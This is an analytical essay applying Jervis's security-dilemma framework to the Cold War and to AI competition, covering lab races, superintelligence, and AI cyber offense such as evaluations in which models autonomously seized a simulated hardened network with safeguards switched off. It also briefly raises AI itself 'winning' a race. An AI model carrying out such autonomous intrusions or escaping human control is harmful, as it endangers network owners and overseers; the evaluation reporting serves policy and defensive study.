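If nobody can find the submarines, the same forces belong in World 4. One side's submarine missiles don't threaten the other's, so each side can base the number it needs on how much destruction would deter an attack. It has no military reason to match its rival, and "the crucial nexus in the arms race is severed." In a crisis, neither side gains by striking first. An aggressor can reveal itself by building a force to hunt submarines, but that force won't find them.

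States in World 4 would still quarrel, but Jervis expects them to rely more on nonmilitary pressure. He thinks the existing distribution of territory and influence would tend to stay fixed. The superpowers could still fight below the nuclear level over matters other than their homelands.

World 4 also requires that governments not take limited nuclear war seriously. In the 1970s Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger wanted the United States to be able to strike selected targets without launching its whole arsenal. Supporters of such plans feared that a stronger enemy could destroy American forces a few at a time, leaving the United States to choose between hitting Soviet cities, which would bring retaliation, and using up its remaining missiles. Jervis replied that the ability to fight this kind of war would serve equally well to resist Soviet pressure and to apply American pressure. Offensive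 and defensive postures would again look alike, and even a submarine-based force would move to World 2.

Jervis thought the United States could prevent a limited nuclear strike largely by talking. If it kept insisting that any nuclear war would get out of control, an enemy would not dare launch a limited strike, because it could not count on a limited reply. The same submarines can therefore fit World 2 or World 4, depending on what their owners believe about nuclear war.

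### The same game with different numbers

The two columns of the table differ in the confidence threshold for the stag hunt. Let CC be 4 and DD be 2 in every world. Where defense has the advantage, let CD be 1.5 and DC be 3. The threshold is then 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or one third. An offense advantage lowers CD and raises DC, so in the left-hand column let CD be −4 and DC be 3.8. The threshold rises to 6 / (0.2 + 6), or about 97 percent.

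Distinguishability affects how sure a government can be of its rival's intentions. Suppose a government starts out 70 percent sure that its rival accepts the status quo and will hold back. If all states buy the same weapons, looking at the rival's arsenal doesn't change that estimate. But suppose that status-quo states never buy offensive weapons and that 95 percent of aggressors visibly have them. A government that sees only defensive weapons can then be 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05), or about 98 percent, sure that its rival accepts the status quo.

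| | Confidence needed | Confidence after looking | What the government does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World 1 | 97% | 70% | Arms |
| World 2 | 33% | 70% | Holds back |
| World 3 | 97% | 98% | Holds back, but only just |
| World 4 | 33% | 98% | Holds back |

The 70 percent figure is too high for World 1, because a status-quo rival there faces the same threshold and will probably arm too. The result for World 3 is sensitive to the share of aggressors that can hide their offensive weapons. If one in ten could do so, instead of one in twenty, confidence would reach only 96 percent and the government would arm.

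When offensive and defensive postures can be told apart, a government can also wait and see. Suppose a state in World 3 that has held back spots its rival's offensive buildup in time nine times out of ten and then arms too, so that both get 2. Its average payoff when the rival defects rises from −4 to 1.4. The rival's average payoff for defecting against a state that holds back falls from 3.8 to 2.18, because it usually ends up in an arms race. The threshold drops from 97 percent to about 25 percent, or to 73 percent if the warning comes in time only half the time. The stronger the offense, the earlier the warning has to come, which fits Jervis's view that World 3 is stable only when the offense advantage is modest.

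### Degrees and mistaken beliefs

Few real situations match a cell exactly, and Jervis concedes that his definitions are not always clear and that many cases are hard to judge. The four worlds are best understood as the extremes of two scales, since the threshold can take any value between 33 and 97 percent as CD and DC change. It is often easier to tell which way a new weapon moves a rivalry than to say which cell the rivalry is in. Small technical changes can move it a long way. In the missile examples above, Worlds 1 and 2 differ only in the number of warheads on each missile.

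A single period can also belong in two cells, one for what leaders believed and one for what their weapons could do. Jervis puts Europe before 1914 near World 1 because its leaders believed in the offense, though historians now dispute how far they did. He adds that Europe would have been in World 4 if those leaders had understood the available technology. But he also says that offensive and defensive postures in Europe looked alike for most of the decades before the war, which, if true, makes World 2 a better fit. The two statements are compatible only if he means that the powers could have chosen a plainly defensive posture of forts and trenches but did not.

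In Jervis's account, leaders' mistakes made Europe more dangerous in 1914, but ignorance made the superpowers safer in the 1950s, when their weapons belonged in World 1. Anyone placing a rivalry in the table therefore has to say whether the cell describes the leaders' beliefs or the weapons' real effects.

### Greedy states

The table describes the prospects of states that want only to keep what they have. If most serious conflicts come from states that want more, the table may leave out the main cause. Randall Schweller made this criticism in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996). According to Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Schweller holds that there is no security dilemma when a greedy state exists. States that arm against a state that really is greedy have correctly identified a threat, and better communication would not help them.

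Glaser disagrees. He calls states "greedy" if they have reasons to expand other than security, and points out that they may want security as well. A state that cares only about its safety may find it useful to take territory when its rival is greedy, and so have prisoner's dilemma preferences instead of stag hunt ones. Some of Glaser's colleagues in game theory objected that a player's payoffs should not depend on who the opponent is, and he agreed that a game with several rounds would model this better.

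Schweller's criticism is strongest when everyone knows who the aggressor is, as Britain and France did by September 1939. Governments usually don't know, so two status-quo states can each arm in case the other is greedy. How much harm this does depends on Jervis's two variables. The criticism still limits what the table can explain, because even in the right-hand column, where attacking is hard, a sufficiently greedy state may look for a way around its neighbors' defenses.

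### What arms reveal

Glaser also found a gap in Jervis's account of how fear grows. Jervis says that states often can't infer a rival's motives from its forces and so tend to assume the worst. Glaser objects that this is a logical error, because if a greedy state and a frightened one would buy exactly the same weapons, the purchase should not change a rational observer's opinion of the buyer's motives.

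He credits Andrew Kydd with an explanation that does not depend on faulty reasoning. The observer only needs to think that its rival may already feel safe. Suppose it believes there is a 70 percent chance that the rival wants only security, that half of security-seeking states feel safe and would buy no more weapons, and that greedy states always buy. If the rival then buys weapons, that estimate falls to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.3), or about 54 percent. A frightened state looks greedier each time it arms because its neighbor doesn't realize how frightened it is. This can happen in World 1 or World 2, where weapons don't reveal a state's motives.

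Glaser later built these points into a larger theory in *Rational Theory of International Politics*, which identifies three influences on a state's strategy: its motives, its material circumstances, and its information, above all about its adversary's motives. Jervis's two variables are mainly material, although distinguishability also affects information. Adding motives and information improves the scheme but makes it harder to use, because outsiders can count a state's missiles more easily than they can judge its motives.

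Greedy and insecure states call for different policies. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser writes that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it, which for the United States facing China or Russia would mean strengthening its military advantages and communicating its resolve. When dealing with an insecure state, a government also has to consider that its own measures may add to that state's fear. The choice is hardest in World 1, where the weapons that deter a greedy rival also alarm an insecure one. In World 4, defensive forces can deter a greedy rival and reassure an insecure one, so misjudging a rival's motives does much less harm.

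Even in World 4, a defensive posture does not prove that a state is satisfied. A greedy state that sees no chance of a successful attack has little reason to spend money on offensive weapons. Its forces may look just like those of a satisfied state until a new technology makes attack worthwhile.

### The Cold War

From the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union acquired a second-strike capability, neither superpower could expect to disarm the other. In the table's terms, defense had the advantage, at least for the two homelands. Many political scientists hold that two dominant powers in that position should easily have found mutual security, yet the Cold War went on for more than twenty years.

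Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, concluded that the Cold War was mostly not a security dilemma. Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls reading the article three or four times before he was sure this was the argument. When they first met, he asked Jervis, "If the Cold War is not a security dilemma, then what is?", and Jervis answered with questions of his own.

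Jervis reasoned that if the Cold War had been a true security dilemma, both sides would have accepted the status quo, and the main obstacle to a settlement would have been each side's fear that the other would exploit it. Behavior alone can't show whether this was the case, so he turned to the archives and memoirs. They contained no serious Soviet plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. But Soviet leaders believed that history was moving toward communism and that they had a duty to help it along. In a memorandum that the Politburo adopted in January 1967, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko wrote that the main principle of American foreign policy was to preserve the status quo, and that the spread of communism could not be stopped.

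The United States would gladly have preserved the status quo, but its leaders did not believe this was possible either. A 1952 State Department planning paper predicted that "One side will gain and the other will decline". The United States therefore tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever it could, and defensive motives produced policies that were offensive in effect. Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma, which more trust would not be enough to solve. Both sides may be willing to give up expansion in return for safety, but shifts in power, new technology, events outside their control or their own high demands make safety unattainable.

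Some parts of the Cold War did fit his original theory. The Soviet army in Europe was larger than it needed to be and organized for attack, although Jervis sees no reason to believe that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked, all-out attack after 1950. Western governments had to assume the worst, and the United States responded with larger nuclear forces and more ways to use them, which threatened the Soviet Union in turn. A defensive Soviet posture would have reassured the West and made both sides safer, as Mikhail Gorbachev later saw. The superpowers were thus in a better world when it came to nuclear attack on their homelands than when it came to the armies facing each other in Germany.

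The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how hard it can be to classify motives as offensive or defensive, because the answer depends on how far back one traces the reasons. At first, each side seemed to be only trying to keep the other in check. Later research suggested that Nikita Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which is an offensive aim. But he probably wanted to press the West over Berlin in order to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which are defensive aims.

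Both sides' behavior during the Cuban missile crisis is easier to reconcile with the table. Leaders were terrified of nuclear war, and that fear made them cautious, whereas in World 1 it would have been a reason to strike first. John F. Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, though in retrospect he probably did not need to, and Khrushchev probably could have extracted a public promise but did not try.

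Jervis's later view narrows the table's use but leaves the reasoning behind it intact. A defense advantage can keep a rivalry from turning into war, as it probably did in 1962, without making the rivals cooperate. In 1978 he hoped that American leaders could make nuclear superiority politically meaningless by refusing to believe in it. In 2001 he wrote that the leaders of both superpowers had never been convinced that mutual security was easy. They thought they had to prove their resolve, and American leaders feared that losing one country to communism would lead to the loss of others. In his account, the Cold War ended only after fundamental changes in the Soviet Union, including Gorbachev's decision to stop treating international politics as a class struggle. These changes altered what the Soviet Union wanted, and a state's goals are not one of the table's two variables.

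## What offense, defense and posture mean in AI competition

"AI competition" can mean armies adopting AI, governments or companies racing to build a system powerful enough to dominate everyone else, or laboratories deciding how much effort to put into making their systems safe. Attack and defense refer to different things in each case, so two people who agree on the facts can still put AI in different cells of Jervis's table.

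| | Military reading | Dominance reading | Laboratory reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players | Governments and their armed forces | Governments, companies or both | AI laboratories |
| Attack | Using AI to destroy forces, disable computer systems or take territory | Using the finished system to subdue rivals, or striking a rival's program before it succeeds | Work on capabilities |
| Defense | Using AI to stop such attacks | Forces the finished system could not overcome, and protection for one's own program | Work on safety |
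| Cooperation | Holding back a dangerous use of AI | Slowing down or stopping short | Giving safety a large share of effort |
| Defection | Adopting that use anyway | Racing ahead | Neglecting safety to gain capabilities |
| Posture | Forces that contain AI, cyber tools and the rules for using them | Chips, data centers, researchers, models and plans | The division of staff, money and computing power |

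Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, use "offense" and "defense" in yet another way, to ask whether an AI system endangers or protects society as a whole, whoever uses it. That question matters to a company deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't fit Jervis's table, which describes a pair of rivals.

### Armies that use AI

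Jervis's terms apply with little adjustment when armies use AI against each other. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defense analyst Paul Scharre (2021) describes a competition in speed. Machines decide faster than people, so an army that lets them decide may beat one that waits for human approval, even if some of the decisions are bad. Its rival then has to automate too. Neither ends up ahead, and both have less control over how a war escalates and ends.

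Scharre compares this to stock markets, where programs that trade in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on a circuit breaker themselves.

An army's AI is harder to count than its missiles. Meserole (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* that armies build it into tanks, aircraft, submarines, command centers and supply systems. Corsi and colleagues note that the same system can also favor attackers in one field and defenders in another.

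### A race to dominance

An "AI race" often means a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as humans, or to superintelligence, which would far surpass them. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first.

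In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller lists what advocates of AGI have said it could bring: weapons that nobody can resist, defenses that even a large nuclear attack could not penetrate, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a state with such advantages might end anarchy by ruling everyone else. A state that held back while its rival gained them would then be at the rival's mercy, which makes CD very low. James Fearon, in the same collection as Mueller, doubts that AGI could free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, CD is much higher for nuclear powers.

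It is less obvious what a cooperating state would have to give up. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two promises states might want from each other. The more demanding one is that AI development will leave the balance of power among the major states roughly unchanged. The other is that no state's AI will threaten another's sovereignty, in particular by undermining its nuclear deterrent, though the balance could still shift. A country that grew much richer than its rivals through AI would break the first promise but might keep the second.

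### Ray's mapping

Alex Ray applied Jervis's table to AI laboratories in an online post, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He treats capabilities as offense and safety as defense. Capabilities are roughly the ability to take strategically powerful actions with AI, and safety means roughly that AI systems in use are under control and pose no catastrophic threat. The advantage lies with whichever one brings strategic gains to organizations that invest disproportionately in it. The other variable is whether outsiders can credibly tell which of the two an organization favors.

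| | Capabilities have the advantage | Safety has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders cannot tell the postures apart | World 1: doubly dangerous | World 2: a strategic dilemma, but the players may reach an equilibrium without conflict |
| Outsiders can tell the postures apart | World 3: no security dilemma; open pursuit of capabilities gives warning, and others can negotiate or respond | World 4: doubly stable |

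Ray said, "If this analogy fits, I think we're in World 1." But he had studied the theory only lightly, and he thought the analogy felt weak and didn't fit the original theory in several ways. He called it interesting but "not really a valuable strategic insight".

He had particular trouble imagining a world in which safety has the advantage. A laboratory with a reputation for safety may recruit staff, win public support and attract partners more easily, but it can get these benefits by merely seeming safe. Ray adds that Jervis's theory has the same problem.

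His second variable also combines distinguishability with observability. Outsiders may be unable to tell a capabilities posture from a safety posture because the same experiments serve both purposes, the point Ray most wanted to clarify, or because a laboratory keeps its budget secret. Publishing the budget would solve only the second problem.

### Is safety work a fort?

Safety work, as Ray defines it, protects a laboratory and everyone else from the laboratory's own systems. Unlike a fort, which protects its owner from a hostile neighbor, it does nothing to stop a rival from using a more capable system against the laboratory or taking its customers.

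A formula from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows the difference. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, ψ, which is how much each unit of the rival's capability reduces the country's security. If both countries have a capability of 10 and ψ is 0.5, each has a security of 5. If one then pauses to work on safety while the other advances to 14, the first country's security falls to 10 − 7, or 3. A fort would lower ψ, but safety work does not. If a fort cut ψ to 0.25, the country that paused would have a security of 6.5 and could let its rival go ahead.

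The formula leaves out accidents, which are the main reason for safety work. A laboratory can also reduce the danger from a rival's accidents by sharing its safety findings, if the rival uses them. Rendall and colleagues favor joint safety research because it would make whoever deploys a superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. But such research would not protect anyone from a rival that controlled its system perfectly and used it to coerce others. Armies also want weapons that work reliably, so some of the same research could make a rival more dangerous.

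In AI competition, the best counterpart to Jervis's fortifications is physical and computer security for the program itself, which Ray's mapping leaves out. Mueller discusses hardening data centers, concealing facilities and building spare capacity, and observes that most such measures provide little offensive power that would make a rival insecure. But they are expensive, and an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, cites RAND research that found leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers.

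### Weapons that earn money

Unlike a battleship, an AI system can earn money for its owner, and most of its uses are civilian. Scharre compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and thinks its largest effects on national power may come through economic growth. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, but rose only 7 percent in Russia. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. A country can therefore fall dangerously behind even if its rival never builds a weapon. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) makes the more hopeful point that treating AI as a zero-sum contest hides the growth it could bring to many countries.

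Income also changes the game. In the stag hunt used earlier, the payoffs were 4 for CC, 3 for DC, 2 for DD and 0 for CD. Suppose a side that builds AI earns the same extra income whatever the other side does. Its payoffs for DC and DD then rise equally.

| Extra income from building | New order of payoffs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | CC, DC, DD, CD | Still a stag hunt, but the confidence threshold rises from 67 to 83 percent |
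| 1.5 | DC, CC, DD, CD | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.5 | DC, DD, CC, CD | Both prefer a race to mutual restraint |

In the last row, both players prefer racing to mutual restraint, so they have no shared interest in restraint for an arms control treaty to secure. Jervis's theory concerns players who prefer mutual restraint, so it applies to AI only if the players think the danger of competing outweighs the income they would give up by holding back.

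### Arriving first and striking first

Jervis's question about timing concerns attacks with existing forces. A company or country that builds a powerful system first has not attacked anyone. Its rivals still have their armies, and they may be able to copy or steal what it built. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use.

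A government that expects an attack may strike first, whereas a laboratory that expects to lose a race hurries, for instance by testing less. According to Brundage, companies in 2023 sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically reported days or weeks of outside testing before a release. He attributes part of the change to more mature safety procedures and part to competition.

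One fear can lead to the other, because a state that cannot win the race might attack the state that is about to. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes both the incentive to rush one's own program and the incentive to stop a rival from starting a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In Mueller's account, an attack could target laboratories, chip factories, power supplies and researchers, using anything from missiles to quiet sabotage. Brundage calls such a war "preemptive", but in the terms used for 1914 it would be preventive, like the war Moltke wanted with Russia.

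Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would risk war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, especially while many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The government might then have only weeks to act, and it would fear the rival reaching superintelligence first almost as much as it would fear a first strike.

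### Companies and states at once

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one among about five companies and the other between the United States and China. Only the race between the two countries is anarchic in Jervis's sense, because no authority can make American and Chinese laboratories follow the same safety rule. The US government could impose such a rule on all American laboratories, so any one of them could accept it without fearing that a domestic competitor would ignore it.

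The races also affect each other. A company may buy more chips only to keep up with a domestic competitor, but a foreign government may see the purchase as a national buildup. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites a study that found Chinese military researchers consistently connected Google DeepMind's abilities with American state power when they reacted to AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program. They had some reason to, since militaries can adopt private systems. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. Other states may hold a government responsible for a posture that its companies chose, whereas the states in Jervis's model choose their own.

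### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and because military spending has not grown fast enough. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, caused by their competition. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent. One estimate put American defense spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defense budget. That figure doesn't measure growth, but it supports Scharre's point, because even a tenfold increase in one year would have raised the whole budget by only about 6 percent. Private investment was much larger, but most of it did not go into weapons.

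The wider competition could still contain a narrower arms race. Jacobsen and Liebetrau see AI speeding up an arms race between offensive and defensive cyber capabilities.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, has a different objection. In a classic arms race the side that gets ahead can win, but in the AI race, she wrote in Time in 2023, the winner might be AI itself. She compared the players to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where anyone who sprints may drown them all. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she concedes that people are racing but denies that this proves racing is in their interest, just as chess champions can play hard at an event that gives prizes only for checkers. Some readers replied that letting a rival go first is no protection, because a city is not safe from the soldiers in its neighbor's wooden horse. That weakens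 the case for letting a rival win, but it doesn't show that hurrying helps. Whether it does depends on how the payoffs account for a shared catastrophe.

A security dilemma can arise without any unusual growth in military spending, and Scharre thinks the term fits AI much better than "arms race" does. Following Glaser, he adds that making a rival less secure is not necessarily a mistake. But the rival's reaction can leave both sides worse off even if neither spends much, for example by making war too fast to control.

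Meserole argued in 2018 that AI creates security dilemmas because nobody knows how rivals will use it or how powerful it will become. Sarah Kreps, in the 2025 collection, also blames uncertainty, and concludes that a fast and transparent advance to AGI might be safer than a slow and opaque one. But uncertainty is only part of Jervis's argument. Japan could see the British fleet and still had reason to fear it. Openness about AI would likewise reassure a rival only if what the rival saw was not threatening.

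Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence is also in dispute. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. They find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but they warn that China may feel compelled to try if Americans keep describing the competition as a race that only one country can win.

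## Does AI favor offense?

AI has made some kinds of attack much cheaper, but whether this amounts to an offense advantage depends on the target. Jervis asked what it costs to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack, and what a state gains by striking first. The evidence is best for the attacks that matter least to a state's survival, because researchers can test an AI model's hacking skills in a few days but can't test whether AI would let one nuclear power disarm another.

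### Breaking into a hardened network

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest simulated network it had ever built. The network, Zero Energy, imitates one at a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from a security firm and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In earlier simulations AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find, but according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network had stronger protections and no planted path. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave the models nothing but a single objective, to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

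| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row don't show that the model never fails, since a model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would manage such a streak about once in twenty tries. But the change since the spring is large. A model first completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, in April. AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber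 capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits of the test. AISI switched off OpenAI's safeguards against helping with hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model. Automated protections were running, but there was no security team, which might well have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold, so the test is better evidence about what happens after a break-in than about the break-in itself. The network was smaller than most company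 networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved them. Tests on real software also show progress, but with more failures. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

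An attack that costs $168 is cheap next to almost any company's security budget. Jervis's question is how much more the company would have to spend to make the same attack fail. Hiring people to watch the network might be enough to stop it, but a test against one fixed defense can't show whether it would be. Some press coverage compared the five months AISI took to build the network with the five hours the model took to break into it, but a real company needs a network anyway, so the time spent building it shouldn't count as defense.

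### Finding weaknesses and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then develop an exploit, a way of using the weakness to do something the owner never allowed. A defender has to find the weakness and fix it. Better tools for finding weaknesses therefore help both sides, while better tools for developing exploits mainly help the attacker.

This distinction is central to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release when announcing it in April. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about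 three months ahead.

Epoch AI found it much harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at finding weaknesses. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious weaknesses reported was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same weaknesses if anyone had paid to run them. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world, had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in this work is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which weaknesses are serious.

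On this evidence, AI progress in early 2026 helped more with the attacker's part of the work than with the part attackers and defenders share. The difference is smaller than it looks, because defenders can also use an exploit to prove that a suspected weakness is real and needs fixing.

### A head start for defenders

Much of the extra spending came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's attempt to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything as good. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls it a "differential access program". Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations, with up to $100 million in credits, to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models of this class had done a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking a company's own systems to find the holes) in under three weeks. Defenders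 can also get results with smaller efforts. In a two-week exercise on its own research platform, AISI used a range of advanced models and found, among other problems, an error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

The head start lasts until attackers get a comparable model. Their most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. On The Last Ones, open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months, according to The Decoder, and one standard test run cost about $85 with an older Anthropic model but $1.19 with DeepSeek's. AISI cautions that the past gap does not predict whether open models will match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, seven months is plenty of time for a software company that can update its products every week, but very little for a hospital or power plant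 with equipment that nobody has updated in years.

For those months, the program that protects American software also leaves American companies with the best hacking tools. Other governments have noticed, and *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) lists China's top intelligence official among those who have voiced concern about what advanced AI will do to cybersecurity.

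### Attackers first, defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, give a reason to expect AI to help attackers at first and defenders eventually. In their model of a ground invasion, when both armies are small for the length of the border, adding soldiers to each helps the attacker, who can send them through unguarded stretches. Once the defender has enough soldiers to guard the whole border, adding more to each army helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in swarms of armed drones and in software, where AI lets both sides find many more flaws.

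Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same, independent chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses.

| Chance of finding a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99% |
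| 90% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The number of usable flaws peaks when each side finds half of all flaws. But an attacker may need only one usable flaw, and its chance of having one hardly falls until the defender finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks AI will eventually make it feasible to find and patch every flaw in a given program. Judging by the table, a defender who finds most flaws but not nearly all of them gains little protection against an attacker who needs only one.

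Real software departs from these assumptions in ways that can favor either side. Two sides that use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves fewer for the attacker. But programmers keep writing new code, and attackers can still use a flaw the defender has found until everyone who runs the program installs the fix.

The argument also covers only growth in quantity. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the effects of a new kind of force are much harder to predict, because both sides must discover new tactics by trial and error. AISI reported that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier simulations. Some of the recent change may therefore be a change in kind, with effects that are harder to predict.

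Events in Britain in 2026 look like the early part of the curve. In September Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. Software makers were then issuing patches at record rates, and the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Observers had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting familiar kinds of weakness, but faster and at lower cost, in organizations that had neglected basic precautions (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

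### Is there a single cyber balance?

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that anyone can usefully define one balance for all of cyber conflict. The balance could refer to the costs of attack and defense, the damage attacks do, a state's ability to coerce others, or the inconvenience of security measures such as passwords. These measures can favor different sides, and AI will benefit a ransomware gang, a foreign intelligence service and a teenage hacker differently.

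Lohn collected nine arguments that favor offense and nine that favor defense. Attackers choose their targets and timing, and they need only one success. Defenders must keep their systems running while they repair them, and they face more bureaucracy. But defenders design the networks that attackers must cross, can monitor activity there, and outnumber attackers. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged.

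Comparing cyber offense and defense dollar for dollar is particularly hard. In earlier work, Lohn and several colleagues showed that cost estimates for offensive cyber operations vary by a factor of a million, so nobody can say whether a dollar of defense offsets a dollar of attack. It is easier to say which way a new model moves the balance, and in 2026 the Astra and Mythos models probably moved it toward offense.

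Late in his life, Jervis worked with Jason Healey and Divyam Nandrajog to compile 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, and Lohn also examines these. According to several of them, cyber capabilities are short-lived, surprise matters more than in other kinds of conflict, and states are likely to use cyber weapons in a first strike. A government that has prepared an attack through a software flaw can lose that option whenever the other side installs a patch. If AI speeds up patching, that government has more reason to act early.

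It is less clear what a state would gain from launching cyberattacks. Many scholars regard the effects of past cyberattacks as small and reversible, and Lohn notes that Russia relied mostly on conventional weapons when it invaded Ukraine. A state that holds back in cyber competition while its rival does not will lose secrets and money. That lowers CD somewhat, but it doesn't put the state at its rival's mercy unless the rival can reach essential systems, such as the state's power grid or the systems that control its nuclear weapons.

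### Codes that need replacing

Cryptography, which keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, gives a clearer example of an attacker's advantage and of how it can end. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

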